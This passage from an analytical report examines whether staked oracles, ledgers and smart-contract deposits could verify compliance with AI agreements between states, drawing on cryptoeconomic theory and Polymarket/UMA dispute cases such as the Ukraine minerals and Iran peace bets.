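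Buterin also considered letting each round of voting decide who earned the rewards in the previous round. If voters expect an attacker to buy a single round far in the future, they have a reason to vote with the attacker in every round leading up to it, so the scheme does not force the attacker to corrupt every future round, as it seems to. Another idea was for voters to split their votes so that the truth wins narrowly and some of them still collect the bribe. This fails because each voter earns more by abandoning the plan and always voting for the lie.

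The growing deposits therefore seem the most useful of these ideas, but they only make the attack more expensive. Buterin wrote that people might be "comfortable with assuming that attackers of that size do not exist". In a follow-up post, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, Buterin (2015) acknowledged that a large enough attacker can still exploit many such systems.

Another reply is to take the final decision away from the voters. Under the EIGEN design, someone who thinks that reporters lied can create a new version of the token that excludes the accused reporters' holdings, but must destroy some of their own old tokens to do it. Other holders can exchange old tokens for new ones, and the services that rely on the network choose which version to accept, so an attacker who buys most of the votes still can't make them accept the result. If the services choose the new version, the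 accused reporters are left with tokens that nobody wants, and if they stay with the old one, the challenger has lost money.

The split takes time, and Eigen Labs says the accused reporters may keep doing damage until the exchange period ends. The deposits therefore have to exceed all the harm possible in that period. Eigen Foundation says splits should happen very rarely. When the white paper came out in May 2024, CoinDesk's *The Protocol* (2024) reported that the mechanism was not finished.

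Insurance can compensate the victims of an attack. Most ledgers destroy the deposits they slash, which punishes the attacker but doesn't repay the victims. Under the STAKESURE proposal, users bid in advance for a claim on those deposits, which pays out if an attack occurs. The system still destroys part of the money, because otherwise an attacker could buy the insurance and get the whole deposit back. Deb and colleagues want this protection partly because their safety condition covers only attackers who seek profit, and some may act out of malice. STAKESURE pays out only for violations that anyone can prove from the ledger. The EIGEN paper extends the idea to disputed facts by paying victims with the tokens that the new version withholds from the liars.

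### How the bill grows with the prize

Even if deposits deter attackers, someone has to pay reporters to lock up their money. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, asks how much it costs to keep an open, anonymous network honest without help from the law. Eric Budish, an economist at the University of Chicago, gets an answer in three steps:

1. People join the network until the reward only just covers their costs. If they commit N units of computing power or stake, and each unit costs c per period, then the reward per period is p = N × c.
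2. An attacker needs more than the honest participants have. If the attacker commits A times as much for t periods, the attack costs A × t × N × c. That has to be more than V, the value of a successful attack.
3. Putting the two together, p has to be more than V ÷ (A × t).

The network therefore has to pay out, in every period, an amount proportional to V, the largest prize an attacker might want. In Budish's main example, based on Bitcoin, the cheapest attack costs about 20 periods' worth of rewards, so the network has to spend about 5% of V every ten minutes, even if nobody ever attacks.

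| Value of a successful attack | Yearly cost of preventing it |
|---|---|
| $1 million | $2.6 billion |
| $1 billion | $2.6 trillion |
| $40 billion | $105 trillion, about the whole world's output in 2023 |

The costs fall steeply if an attack also destroys the attacker's capital, whether or not it succeeds. Using Bitcoin's figures, Budish finds a roughly 2,500-fold improvement, which would bring the cost of protection against a $100 billion attack to just over $100 billion a year. But if the capital is destroyed because the currency collapses, honest holders lose too, and someone who wants the collapse has a new reason to attack. Courts could seize the capital instead, but then the network would depend on the legal system it was supposed to replace, so the remaining option is slashing.

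*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) shows when slashing can punish an attacker without also hurting honest participants. This depends on whether honest participants stay online and whether their messages arrive within a known time.

| Assumptions | Attackers that the ledger cannot be sure of punishing |
|---|---|
| Messages arrive in time, but honest participants may go offline | Those with half or more of the resources |
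| Honest participants stay online, but messages may take arbitrarily long | Those with a third or more |
| Honest participants stay online and messages arrive in time | Those with two-thirds or more of the stake |

In the first two cases, any attacker big enough to create conflicting records is also big enough to escape targeted punishment. Slashing can work in the third case, but only if there is proof of who is guilty and honest participants both receive it before the guilty withdraw their deposits and agree on a corrected record.

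These results concern conflicting ledger entries. A false report about a data centre creates no such conflict, so even the favourable result does not apply.

An attacker can also stall the network. Ethereum needs two-thirds of the stake to sign each block, so anyone with more than a third can halt it by staying silent, and others may be unable to tell this from a network fault. Budish calculates that halting Ethereum for a day would cost the attacker 0.09% of the honest stake, or about $30 million at the 2023 total, and halting it for a week would cost 4.68%. Even a day's delay could matter if a large hidden site was in the middle of a banned training run.

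Governments would probably prefer a network with known members, and Budish says that his critique does not cover databases that rely on traditional sources of trust. But Gans and Gandal (2019), in *More (or Less) Economic Limits of the Blockchain*, find that fixing the number of participants saves no more than an open network could save by adjusting its rewards. Both can be right if the savings come from being able to punish members by means outside the network, rather than from closing the membership.

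Budish compares attacking a network to invading a country. An invader has to consider the soldiers at the border, but also reinforcements and later retaliation. A network that relies only on deposits is like a country that has to keep its whole army at the border all the time. Two countries with an AI agreement can retaliate against each other, which may deter cheating far more cheaply than reporters' deposits could.

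### Why reporters stop checking

The discussion so far has assumed that reporters know the truth and only decide whether to tell it, but finding it out costs money. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named the resulting problem the verifier's dilemma in a study of ledgers whose members are supposed to check each other's calculations. A member who checks a demanding calculation falls behind those who skip the check in the race for the next reward. Rational members therefore skip it, and wrong results can get through.

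Something like this happened to Bitcoin on 4 July 2015, when the ledger temporarily split because some participants had built on an invalid block without checking it. Ethereum had the same weakness. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues, 2020) noted that Ethereum paid its miners nothing for verification.

Paying checkers for the violations they find helps, but only up to a point. Suppose a check costs k, finds a violation with probability q, and earns a reward of r if it does. Checking is profitable on average only if q × r is greater than k. As behavior improves, q falls and checkers have less reason to look. Once nobody is looking, cheating becomes profitable again. In simple models, some people therefore cheat and some checkers check, and larger penalties make cheating rarer without ending it.

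*How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) suggests rewarding people who find errors in outsourced calculations and penalising false alarms. Other designs plant deliberate errors so that there is always something to find. Neither approach transfers easily to AI agreements. A penalty for false alarms would discourage reporters with suggestive but incomplete evidence, which is often the only kind available about a secret programme. Planting errors would require a government to knowingly submit false declarations to its rival, and the rival might object even if it had agreed to the practice.

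A reward for matching the majority makes the dilemma worse. A reporter who always answers "compliant" can skip examining the evidence and still agree with everybody else in most months. Unanimous reports would look the same whether the reporters had examined the evidence or copied the declaration.

### When the attacker is a government

The condition that a lie must cost more than it earns compares two sums of money, but a government that breaks an AI agreement mainly wants a strategic advantage. Nobody has a convincing way to express in tokens the value of training a forbidden model a year before a rival. STAKESURE addresses a similar problem by having users choose how much insurance to buy, which reveals how much they stand to lose. An exchange can choose an amount because it knows how many dollars it is about to pay out. Country B has no such figure, and a payment in tokens would not restore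 its security if Country A had cheated.

Buterin's suggestion that large enough attackers might not exist is also hard to accept for AI agreements. Budish and colleagues list an unfriendly nation-state among the possible attackers. In 2023 a third of the stake in Ethereum, one of the largest staked systems, was worth about $11 billion, which a major power could afford for something it considered vital. A specialised network for AI reports would presumably have much less at stake. Equipping a secret site with 10,000 H100s would have cost roughly $300 million at 2025 prices, so a government that built such a site would already have shown that it will spend heavily.

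Rivalry weakens one part of the bribery argument. Buterin's example of a costless attack on Bitcoin assumes that the harm falls on many victims, none of whom has a strong enough reason to oppose the attacker alone. In an agreement between countries A and B, the victim of A's bribery is B's government, which is also rich and has a strong reason to resist. If A offers bribes, B can offer more. This might stop A from winning cheaply, but the finding would then depend on which country was willing to pay more. B could also use its money to get a false finding against A.

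Governments can also pressure reporters without bribing them, by arresting them, threatening their families or revoking their companies' licences. None of the formulas above includes these threats, which may cost a government almost nothing to make. A reporter who fears prison is unlikely to tell the truth just to keep a deposit. Using a reporter abroad instead may help, but that person probably has less access to the site.

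That lack of access may be the most serious difficulty, because it undermines the reason for expecting honest answers. People can coordinate on the truth about yesterday's share price because they can all look it up. Eigen Labs distinguishes violations that the ledger can prove, violations on which any reasonable observer would agree, and violations that only the victim can detect. In its example of the last kind, the owner of a secret knows that the people guarding it have leaked it, but outsiders can't tell whether the owner is lying. Country B would be in a similar position if its evidence came from a spy.

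The EIGEN paper proposes splitting the token only for violations on which observers would agree, some of which can be seen only by people watching at the time. It says that a large body of users should have first-hand evidence, and warns of "intersubjective collapse", in which honest users disagree about whether a violation happened. In an AI agreement, most token holders would see a signed report or a "pass" from a guarded test site, along with an accusation from one government and a denial from the other. Many would choose the version of the token backed by the government they already trusted. Both versions could then keep some of their value, and reporters who lied would still have tokens they could sell.

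## The record of staked oracles in use

Token holders already make choices like this. Polymarket is an online exchange where people bet on events from baseball games to wars. When users disagree about who won, a staked network called UMA (Universal Market Access) decides. UMA's records are on a public ledger, so researchers can count how often the process runs smoothly. Its best-known failures include two cases about whether governments had reached an agreement.

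### How Polymarket settles a bet

Each yes-or-no question on Polymarket has a "yes" token and a "no" token. After the event one of them pays $1 and the other pays nothing, so someone has to tell the smart contract which one won. Written rules name the source of evidence, the end date and the treatment of odd cases, and they take precedence over the question's title. According to Polymarket's documentation, the process has five steps:

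1. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a bond, typically $750.
2. For the next two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by putting down an equal bond. If nobody does, the proposal becomes final, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. If someone does dispute it, a new round of proposals begins.
4. If someone disputes the new proposal as well, the holders of UMA's token decide. They argue over the evidence on the chat service Discord for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about 48 hours.
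5. The contract pays the winners.

An undisputed proposal takes about two hours, while a dispute can take four to six days. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the whole bond.

UMA weights votes by the number of tokens each voter has staked. Voters submit sealed votes and reveal them later, which makes it harder for them to copy each other. UMA penalises voters who choose the "incorrect" answer, which it defines only by the result of the vote. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* explains that the winning side receives a share of the losing side's tokens.

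*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with other ways of settling bets. Kalshi, a rival exchange, has its own staff decide, which takes more work but means someone can correct a mistake. UMA allows no appeal beyond the vote. It relies instead on the expectation that a corrupt result would lower the price of its token. Liu and colleagues object that this loss is unrelated to what an attacker gains from a particular bet and compensates nobody.

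### How often anyone objects

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructs the history of Polymarket's proposals from ledger records through November 2025. Users had made 159,447 proposals and disputed 1,604 of them, or about 1%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* reports a dispute rate of roughly 1.5% for UMA.

On the newer versions of Polymarket's contracts, most disputes (1,403 of 1,582) restarted the process with a new request, and the next proposal typically arrived within an hour. When someone disputed that proposal too, the median wait for a settlement was about three to four days.

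The usual reason for a dispute is also fairly innocent. Liu and colleagues sorted 3,323 UMA voting records from before June 2026 by their final decision:

| Final decision | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Too early to say | 54% |
| Yes | 25% |
| No | 19% |
| Unknown | 2% |

In more than half the cases, someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. UMA seems to handle these cases well, because it sends the question back and the early proposer loses $750.

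The dispute rate doesn't measure the error rate, though, because a wrong proposal becomes final if nobody notices it within two hours. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* introduces the procedure with a wrongly settled bet on a baseball game between the Astros and the Dodgers, and describes it as quick and efficient "assuming someone is available to dispute any incorrect proposals". Baseball results are highly public and thousands of people may have bet on a game, but far fewer people would be able to notice a false report about a data centre.

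Counting disputes also gives a $500 bet the same weight as a $100 million one. The failures that drew the most attention involved large sums and questions people had strong opinions about.

### The Ukraine minerals vote

In March 2025, Polymarket users could bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Trading reached about $7 million. Someone proposed settling the bet as "yes", although the two governments had not reached an agreement. Someone else disputed this, and the token holders upheld "yes". The governments signed a minerals deal on 30 April, a month after the bet's deadline.

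Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that Polymarket told voters in a clarification that "yes" was premature. After voters chose "yes" anyway, the company acknowledged that the result contradicted its clarification and its users' expectations, but it refused refunds because "this wasn't a market failure". A member of its team called the situation unprecedented and said the company was working with UMA to prevent a repeat.

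Jakobson, in *Polymarket’s $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Debacle Traced to Oracle Whale*, blamed a "whale", traders' slang for someone with a very large holding. In the most widely repeated version, one holder cast 5 million tokens, about a quarter of the votes, through three accounts. Others put the holding at about 1.3 million tokens, and estimates of the profit also conflicted.

Even the larger figure is below the 65% an answer needs to pass, so other people must have voted "yes" as well. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on decentralised prediction markets, suggests that voters may be afraid to support the truth once they see a large holder back a wrong answer, and gives the Ukraine vote as an example. Other voters may have bet on "yes" or sincerely misread the news. Votes cast for any of these reasons look the same on the ledger, which makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone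 attacked the system.

Token concentration is easier to measure. *SoK* reports that the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes in 2025, and the 13 largest controlled more than 65%, enough to pass any answer they agreed on.

Liu and colleagues calculated how much stake a bet needs to be safe. Once the true result is clear, the losing tokens trade for almost nothing. An attacker can buy them cheaply, swing the vote and redeem them for $1 each. The most the attacker can gain is roughly the bet's open interest, the value of all outstanding positions. Controlling the vote takes 65% of the participating stake, so

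required stake = open interest ÷ 0.65.

A bet with $13 million outstanding would need $20 million of stake. Liu and colleagues found that 24 of about 3,000 disputed bets with usable data required more than UMA's voters had staked in total.

That is less than 1% of the sample, and open interest overstates what one attacker is likely to win, since nobody can buy every losing token. But the formula assumes that the attacker forfeits the stake. Under UMA's rules, attackers who win the vote keep their tokens and collect from honest voters, so the margin of safety may be smaller than calculated.

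### A bitcoin sale disclosed a day late

Polymarket users bet on whether Strategy, a company formerly called MicroStrategy and known for buying bitcoin, would sell any of it by 31 May 2026. Michael Saylor, who leads the company, had promised never to sell. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale only on 1 June, in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

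Someone had proposed "no" before traders noticed the filing. After a dispute, the bet still settled as "no". Some token holders defended the result on Discord by pointing out that the announcement came after the deadline.

The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that two losing traders sued Polymarket for breach of contract and deceptive practices. William Wood and Thomas Bush filed their complaint in a New York state court on 3 July, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*. They argue that the market's rules named Strategy's filing as the source of evidence, and that the filing confirmed a bitcoin sale within the period.

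Nobody in this dispute seems to have doubted the facts. The voters had to decide whether a sale counts on the day it takes place or on the day the public learns of it. The traders favored the day of the sale, which looks like the more natural reading, since the question was about selling and a company can hardly report a 31 May sale before the day is over. But the other reading has a practical advantage for anyone running an oracle, because it lets a bet close on time.

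AI agreements would face this problem whenever evidence of a violation arrived after the network had ruled, so their rules would have to specify whether late evidence can reopen a finding.

### Ruling on a peace agreement

The Iran dispute comes closer to an AI agreement than any other case, because token holders had to interpret a document negotiated by two hostile governments. Polymarket users could bet on whether the United States and Iran would reach a "permanent peace deal" by various deadlines. On 14 June 2026 the two countries announced a memorandum of understanding. Someone proposed "yes" as the outcome that night, and others quickly disputed it. Total trading across all the deadlines was then $345 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026).

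In *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, Dina (2026) traces the deadlock to the word "permanent". The rules required an agreement under which hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease" and excluded temporary ceasefires. Timing was also a problem for the 15 June deadline. According to Ynetnews, "yes" required either an official signing or public statements from both governments confirming that they had signed.

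| Requirement | Evidence for "yes" | Evidence for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting end to hostilities | The memorandum declares "the immediate and permanent end of military operations" | It commits both sides to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days and leaves Iran's nuclear programme and sanctions open |
| Signed, or confirmed as signed by both governments, by 15 June | Trump wrote on 14 June that the deal was complete, and Iran's Supreme National Security Council confirmed that the two countries had finalised it | Trump signed on 17 June, and losing bettors contend that the United States never gave the required confirmation before the deadline |

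The case for "yes" is reasonable on the first requirement, because governments can end a war for good and leave other matters to a later treaty, and the 60 days could refer to the talks alone. The case is weaker on the second, because finalising a text isn't the same as signing it.

The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reported on 17 June, while voting was still open, that more than 99% of voting power had nevertheless backed "yes". On the same day Trump told reporters, "If I don't like it, we'll go back to shooting at them." UMA settled the bets as "yes".

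Ynetnews cites a vote analysis by Omer Aganihu, who lost about $2,300 on the bet. He found that the largest of the 565 voters controlled 16.7% of the voting power, the top five 41.7% and the top seven 50.3%. All seven voted "yes". He also linked at least three wallets that had bet on "yes" to "yes" votes. Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?*, which covers the same investigation, reports the objection that seven participants had in effect decided the result.

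The figures don't quite support that. Seven holders with 50.3% would fall short of the 65% threshold. If the final tally was close to the one The Block saw, almost everyone else voted "yes" too, so the result would have been the same without the seven. The wallets that both bet and voted are more worrying, because UMA has no way to exclude voters with money on the outcome.

But near-unanimity isn't strong evidence that "yes" was right, either. A voter who privately favoured "no" on the question of timing, but expected "yes" to win, had a financial reason to vote "yes". Independent readers would probably split on a question this close, so a 99% majority may reflect the reward for agreeing more than the quality of the evidence.

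People could also keep betting during the dispute. A Chinese news report, 杨's *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, points out that this let them bet on the ruling itself, and that voters did not have to reveal their identities or interests. It puts trading on the 15 June deadline at $66 million early in the dispute. The Block put it at more than $120 million two days later, and Ynetnews' final figure is $177 million. The amount a corrupt voter could win probably grew during the vote, but the deposits protecting the vote did not grow with it.

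Some losing bettors threatened legal action. Ynetnews reports that they had sent Polymarket dozens of emails without getting a reply.

### Accurate prices that mislead

Some oracles take prices automatically from exchanges, which removes the need for interpretation, but those prices can be manipulated. In October 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg did this to Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform. He took a large position that would gain if Mango's own token rose, then bought the token on the few exchanges that fed the platform's oracle. His buying drove the price up more than tenfold, and he borrowed about $110 million against the paper profit.

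The oracle reported prices from actual trades. Mango's mistake was to treat a price that one buyer could move as a measure of the token's value. A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but a judge threw out the verdict in 2025, partly because prosecutors had not shown that Eisenberg made a false statement to the platform.

Price feeds remain open to this kind of pressure. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and Shihao Yu of bets settled by Chainlink, a large supplier of price feeds. In these bets, traders can push the market price just before settlement. A country under inspection could similarly manipulate what a sensor measures without tampering with the sensor.

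### Stake and quality in Bittensor

Bittensor deals more directly with AI. It is a network of markets, called subnets, in which people earn tokens for AI work such as answering prompts or training models. Validators score the work, and the scores of validators with more stake count for more. In principle, these staked validators judge the quality of AI systems every day.

Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun examined ledger data from 64 active subnets in a 2025 paper, *Bittensor Protocol*. They found that a small number of participants held much of the stake and collected much of the reward, and that rewards depended overwhelmingly on stake, with quality a poor guide to who got paid. They suggested tying payments more closely to performance and capping the amount of stake that counts. (Sun runs FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, so the criticism comes from a competitor.)

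The study can measure quality only through scores recorded on the ledger, which the validators themselves assign. Even so, it is evidence against the common hope that people with more at stake will judge more carefully, since large holders in Bittensor could earn well without being especially good at the work. For an AI agreement, it would be safer to choose reporters for their technical competence and treat the deposit as a separate requirement.

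### False inputs, captured votes and unclear rules

These failures have three different causes, and larger deposits would address only some of them.

| Kind of failure | What happens | Cases | Would larger deposits help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False input | The network accepts a wrong or misleading report, and nobody stops it in time | The baseball bet; Mango Markets | Partly. They discourage careless proposals but do nothing about a misleading measurement |
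| Captured vote | People with an interest in the result control enough votes to override the evidence | The Ukraine vote, probably | Yes, if the attackers can actually lose them |
| Unclear rule | Reporters agree on the facts but can defend different answers | The Strategy sale; the Iran memorandum | No. They only raise the cost of being in the minority |

A case can belong in more than one row. Bettors who call the Iran ruling a captured vote can point to the wallets on both sides of the bet, but an unclear rule also made those votes easier to defend. A vague question lets an attacker pick the convenient reading and claim to have judged in good faith, whereas a false answer to a precise question openly contradicts the evidence.

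Unclear rules are also hard to eliminate. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), a study of trading on Polymarket, gives the example of the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, where the organisers declared two winners, Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, but the bet allowed for only one. Liu and colleagues mention a dispute over whether an outfit worn by Ukraine's President Zelenskyy counted as a suit. They leave ambiguous questions out of their security model because a network can't sensibly punish people for departing from the correct answer if there isn't one.

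### What the operators changed

UMA and Polymarket have made it harder to submit a bad proposal. A newer version of the system, the Managed Optimistic Oracle, can limit proposals to people on an approved list. OpenZeppelin, a company that audits ledger software, describes it as the old propose-and-dispute process with an administrative layer on top. The company also reviewed a feature for pausing a question before anyone proposes an answer.

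Disputes are rarer on the version of Polymarket's contracts that uses the managed oracle. From Nechepurenko's counts:

| Version of the contracts | First proposals | Disputed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard V2 | 27,831 | 711 | 2.6% |
| Standard V3.1 | 12,916 | 102 | 0.8% |
| Standard V4 (managed oracle) | 55,132 | 144 | 0.3% |

An approved list could well produce this pattern, because experienced proposers are less likely to propose an outcome too early. But the rate had already fallen by more than two-thirds before the managed oracle arrived, and the kinds of bets may have changed between versions. Nechepurenko also warns that the list's existence does not establish which past questions it applied to. Polymarket's documentation still describes proposals as open to anyone.

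Polymarket no longer uses UMA's voters to settle bets on whether an asset's price will go up or down in a set period. Chainlink supplies an average price at the start and another at the end, and a fixed formula compares them, so the same data always gives the same answer. Averaging should also make it more expensive to move the result with a brief burst of trading. This is probably the most complete of the fixes, but it works only for questions that can be settled by arithmetic. An AI agreement raises a few such questions, such as whether a country filed its chip register within 90 days.

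Polymarket also clarifies its rules after betting has begun. Nechepurenko found 1,549 such clarifications by question creators on the ledger, most of them made before anyone had proposed an answer. A clarification can settle an ambiguity with little effort if voters follow it, but in the Ukraine case they did not. The practice would be awkward in an agreement between governments, because whoever writes the clarifications can change what the parties agreed to.

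None of these measures changes who votes. After the Ukraine case, Polymarket promised to prevent a repeat, yet Dina reported in June 2026 that nine token holders controlled half of the voting power. Better screening of proposals may have reduced false inputs, but it did not stop the Strategy and Iran cases because the problems were in the rules and the vote.

Liu and colleagues propose a more thorough change, in which anyone who thinks a vote was wrong can pay to send it to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer could use dishonest voters' stakes to compensate the victims. Stakes would stay locked after the vote, for 48 hours in the version they tested, and a bet too large for the available stake would go straight to the reviewer.

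In a simulation based on data from past disputes, a reward of about $120 would attract enough voters in 99% of the bets that had enough stake behind them, or $480 if checking the facts took longer. These figures assume that checking costs each voter $1 to $4 on average, or 5 to 20 minutes of their time. Inspecting a data centre would cost more than that. The design also depends on a reviewer whom everyone trusts, and two rival governments would struggle to agree on one.

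### From bets to treaties

Polymarket's low dispute rate is weak evidence of how well a staked oracle would work for an AI agreement. Most Polymarket questions are easy, and bettors usually accept the answer. An agreement between rival governments would produce far fewer questions, and the important ones would be those the governments already disagreed about. Polymarket's small group of large political bets is a fairer comparison, and UMA's record on those is poor.

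Anyone could also read Strategy's filing or follow the governments' statements about the Iran deal, so outsiders could at least argue about whether the voters had decided wrongly. If the evidence were classified, as it might be for a secret training run, it would be harder to expose a captured vote or defend an honest one.

A treaty network could do better than UMA in other respects. It could admit only named reporters, require them to declare their interests, and give no weight to the size of their deposits, which would stop a rich holder from buying influence. Negotiators could also spend months defining their terms, whereas a betting site has thousands of questions to write.

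Diplomats are sometimes vague on purpose. The two sides may have been able to sign a memorandum promising a permanent end to the fighting and a final agreement within 60 days because each could interpret it differently at home. An oracle that gives a yes-or-no ruling on such a text undoes the compromise, and the losing government may prefer to leave the agreement rather than accept the ruling of anonymous token holders.

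A losing bettor can also take Polymarket to court in New York, but a government that loses a ruling has no such court to compel its rival to comply. The oracle's answer does not constrain what either government does next. UMA had already paid out on a permanent peace by the time of a later bet listed by Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets. The rules of that bet describe the June memorandum as leading to a "final deal" that the UN Security Council would endorse. In early August, Al Bawaba's *'The US will invade Iran before 2027'* (2026) reported that Trump had called off strikes on Iran and given it a "last chance" to sign a deal.

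## Deposits and ledgers in agreements between states

A ruling would matter more to the losing government if some of its own money depended on the result. In the networks described so far, the deposits belong to the reporters. A few researchers have suggested that states could also deposit money in a smart contract when they sign an agreement, and lose the deposit if they break the agreement. In *Smart treaties*, Lehmann (2025) examines this idea and doubts that it would work.

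### The case for automatic penalties

Nobody can collect a fine from a sovereign state that refuses to pay. In *Fully-automated liberalism*, Reinsberg (2020) argues that smart contracts could get around this problem, because a state that has already deposited the money can't refuse to pay.

Bernhard Reinsberg, a political scientist at the University of Glasgow, uses climate policy as an example. Under the Paris Agreement, countries set their own non-binding targets for cutting emissions. In Reinsberg's version, countries would record their targets on a permissioned ledger and each put down a deposit. If a country missed its target, a smart contract would pay out its deposit, in tokens called "greencoins", to people who had planted trees.

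The contract would need an oracle to report which states had missed a target. One option is internet-connected devices and satellites, which could show, for example, whether a country had preserved its rainforest. Another is a prediction market such as Polymarket, where bettors risk their own money, so the price should reflect what they know. Reinsberg expects the states that most want accurate information to provide the market's initial money.

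Smart contracts could also make side payments cheaper. Governments sometimes reject an agreement because a group at home would lose from it. When Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, he pointed to job losses in carbon-intensive industries, while companies including Apple, Google and Walmart criticised the decision. Reinsberg suggests that such companies could have used smart contracts to compensate the workers, with lower transaction costs and more certainty that everyone would pay. (The companies would still have had to want to pay.)

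A government that makes a deposit constrains its successors, because they face the penalty for leaving the agreement. Reinsberg's boldest claim is that if Barack Obama had put money behind the Paris Agreement, Trump's exit would have sent it to the Green Climate Fund, which could have "fully neutralized" the effect of leaving. That seems too strong, since the effect depends on the size of the deposit. The example is also an easy case for a smart contract, because a formal withdrawal is public and dated. Nobody has to investigate whether it happened, as they would with a secret training run.

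Reinsberg is careful about the conditions:

- States must deposit the money beforehand.
- The contract must be able to judge its terms unambiguously. Strictly speaking, this is possible only for events on the ledger itself, such as a transfer of tokens, though sensors and prediction markets widen the range.
- The terms must cover every contingency in advance. Many treaties contain escape clauses because governments want room to adapt if circumstances change.
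- Powerful states must agree to take part. They may stay out or promise very little, precisely because the penalty is certain, and they are often the states that most need constraining.

An AI agreement would struggle to meet these conditions. Its two most important members would be the United States and China, and both are powerful enough to stay out. Reinsberg treats climate as one of the most favourable cases and names trade, finance and development as similar ones. An expert international organisation may be a better judge of highly technical questions, where few people know enough to bet sensibly. Whether a data centre's work counted as banned training is surely one of those questions.

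### A treaty against attack

Lehmann replies to Reinsberg by asking how anyone would build a smart treaty. Suppose two nations, A and B, are close to war, and each fears that the other will gain an advantage by striking first. They agree that an aggressor must pay its victim. The victim could hardly collect the money during a war, so the two nations deposit it in a smart contract that will pay the victim automatically.

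A then reports an attack, and B denies it. Neither can be the one to tell the contract who is right, because each has an interest in the answer, so they have to give a third party's account the power to signal a violation. The payment may be automatic after that, but enforcement still depends on the third party's judgement.

Lehmann doubts that a prediction market could replace this arbiter. An ordinary market still needs someone to establish the truth before it can pay the winners. A self-resolving market instead treats its own price as the truth, so B pays if the price of "B attacked A" rises past a set level. Lehmann compares such a market to a bubble, because its bets are worth only what other traders will pay for them, and finds very little evidence that it produces the truth.

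This criticism doesn't quite fit Augur, the market Reinsberg discusses most, whose token holders earn fees for reporting outcomes. That makes Augur a staked oracle, closer to UMA than to a self-resolving market. This doesn't save the proposal, though, because UMA's voters have done badly on this kind of question about what two governments did.

Using connected devices is technically possible, but a faulty sensor could trigger a mistaken payment, and whoever runs the devices would become the trusted third party. In an AI agreement, the chips and most of the sensors would be in buildings controlled by the country under suspicion.

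The contract also can't take money from a government's treasury. Lehmann compares it to a ticket machine, which can only give back money that is already inside. If A does more damage than its deposit covers, B can't recover the rest through the contract. The deposit therefore sets a price for breaking the agreement, and a government may pay it if it values the violation more.

### What governments have deposited with banks

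Governments can already put money in escrow, where a third party holds it until someone meets a condition. This doesn't need a ledger. Lehmann gives two precedents, with amounts in 2024 dollars. Iran deposited $3.95 billion in 1981 under the Algiers Accords, the agreement that ended the hostage crisis with the United States. Libya deposited $4.6 billion with a Swiss bank in 2003 to get sanctions over the Pan Am 103 bombing lifted.

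So governments sometimes deposit billions of dollars. Libya's deposit was about 15 times the roughly $300 million that 10,000 H100 chips would have cost at 2025 prices, which suggests that a state could deposit far more than a mid-sized secret site costs. But Iran and Libya were settling existing disputes, so neither deposit shows that a major power would hand over money as security for its future behaviour. Lehmann asks why states haven't used escrow more often.

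Using cryptocurrency instead of dollars in a bank would add several costs:

- **Falling value.** If the currency lost value, the penalty could become too small to deter anyone. States would have to deposit more than they would in ordinary money.
- **Buying and selling.** In 2024, Bitcoin's network created about $30 million of new currency a day. A state supplying a tenth of the network's computing power would need about three and a half years to earn $4 billion. Buying is faster, since Tesla bought $1.5 billion of bitcoin in one quarter, but the state would also need confidence that it could sell such an amount later.
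- **Lost or stolen keys.** If the arbiter lost its secret key, nobody could signal a violation. A thief who stole it could send the money to either side.
- **Publicity.** Anyone could read the terms, the accounts and the transfers. That might build trust, but it would also help an attacker.
- **Reputation and monetary policy.** A government might not want to make cryptocurrency look respectable, because of its links with crime and because central banks do not control it.

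Lehmann grants that a ledger has one real advantage, which is that it can hold the money outside any nation's jurisdiction. That could matter to the United States and China, since each can put pressure on banks. What happens to the money would still depend on the people who run the ledger, as Ethereum's users showed when they reversed a theft in 2016.

Some of these objections apply to any agreement that depends on disputed facts, whether or not it uses a ledger. Others do not apply if the ledger only keeps records.

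| Objection | Ledger for records only | Cryptocurrency deposit | Bank escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone trusted must decide whether a violation happened | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The penalty can't exceed the deposit | No deposit | Yes | Yes |
| The deposit may lose much of its value | No deposit | Yes | Much less likely |
| Billions may be hard to buy or sell | No deposit | Yes | No |
| A lost or stolen key can do serious harm | Yes, though known members can agree on a replacement | Yes, and the loss may be permanent | Bank security matters instead |
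| Outsiders can read the terms | Only if the members allow it | Yes, on an open ledger | No |
| Governments may dislike the association with cryptocurrency | Little | Yes | No |

Only open blockchains are inherently public, although Lehmann treats publicity as part of the nature of all blockchains. As Reinsberg notes, a private ledger can require users to identify themselves before they read anything. The need for an arbiter is a more fundamental problem. It exists whether the money is held on a ledger or in escrow at a bank, because either way someone has to determine whether to release it.

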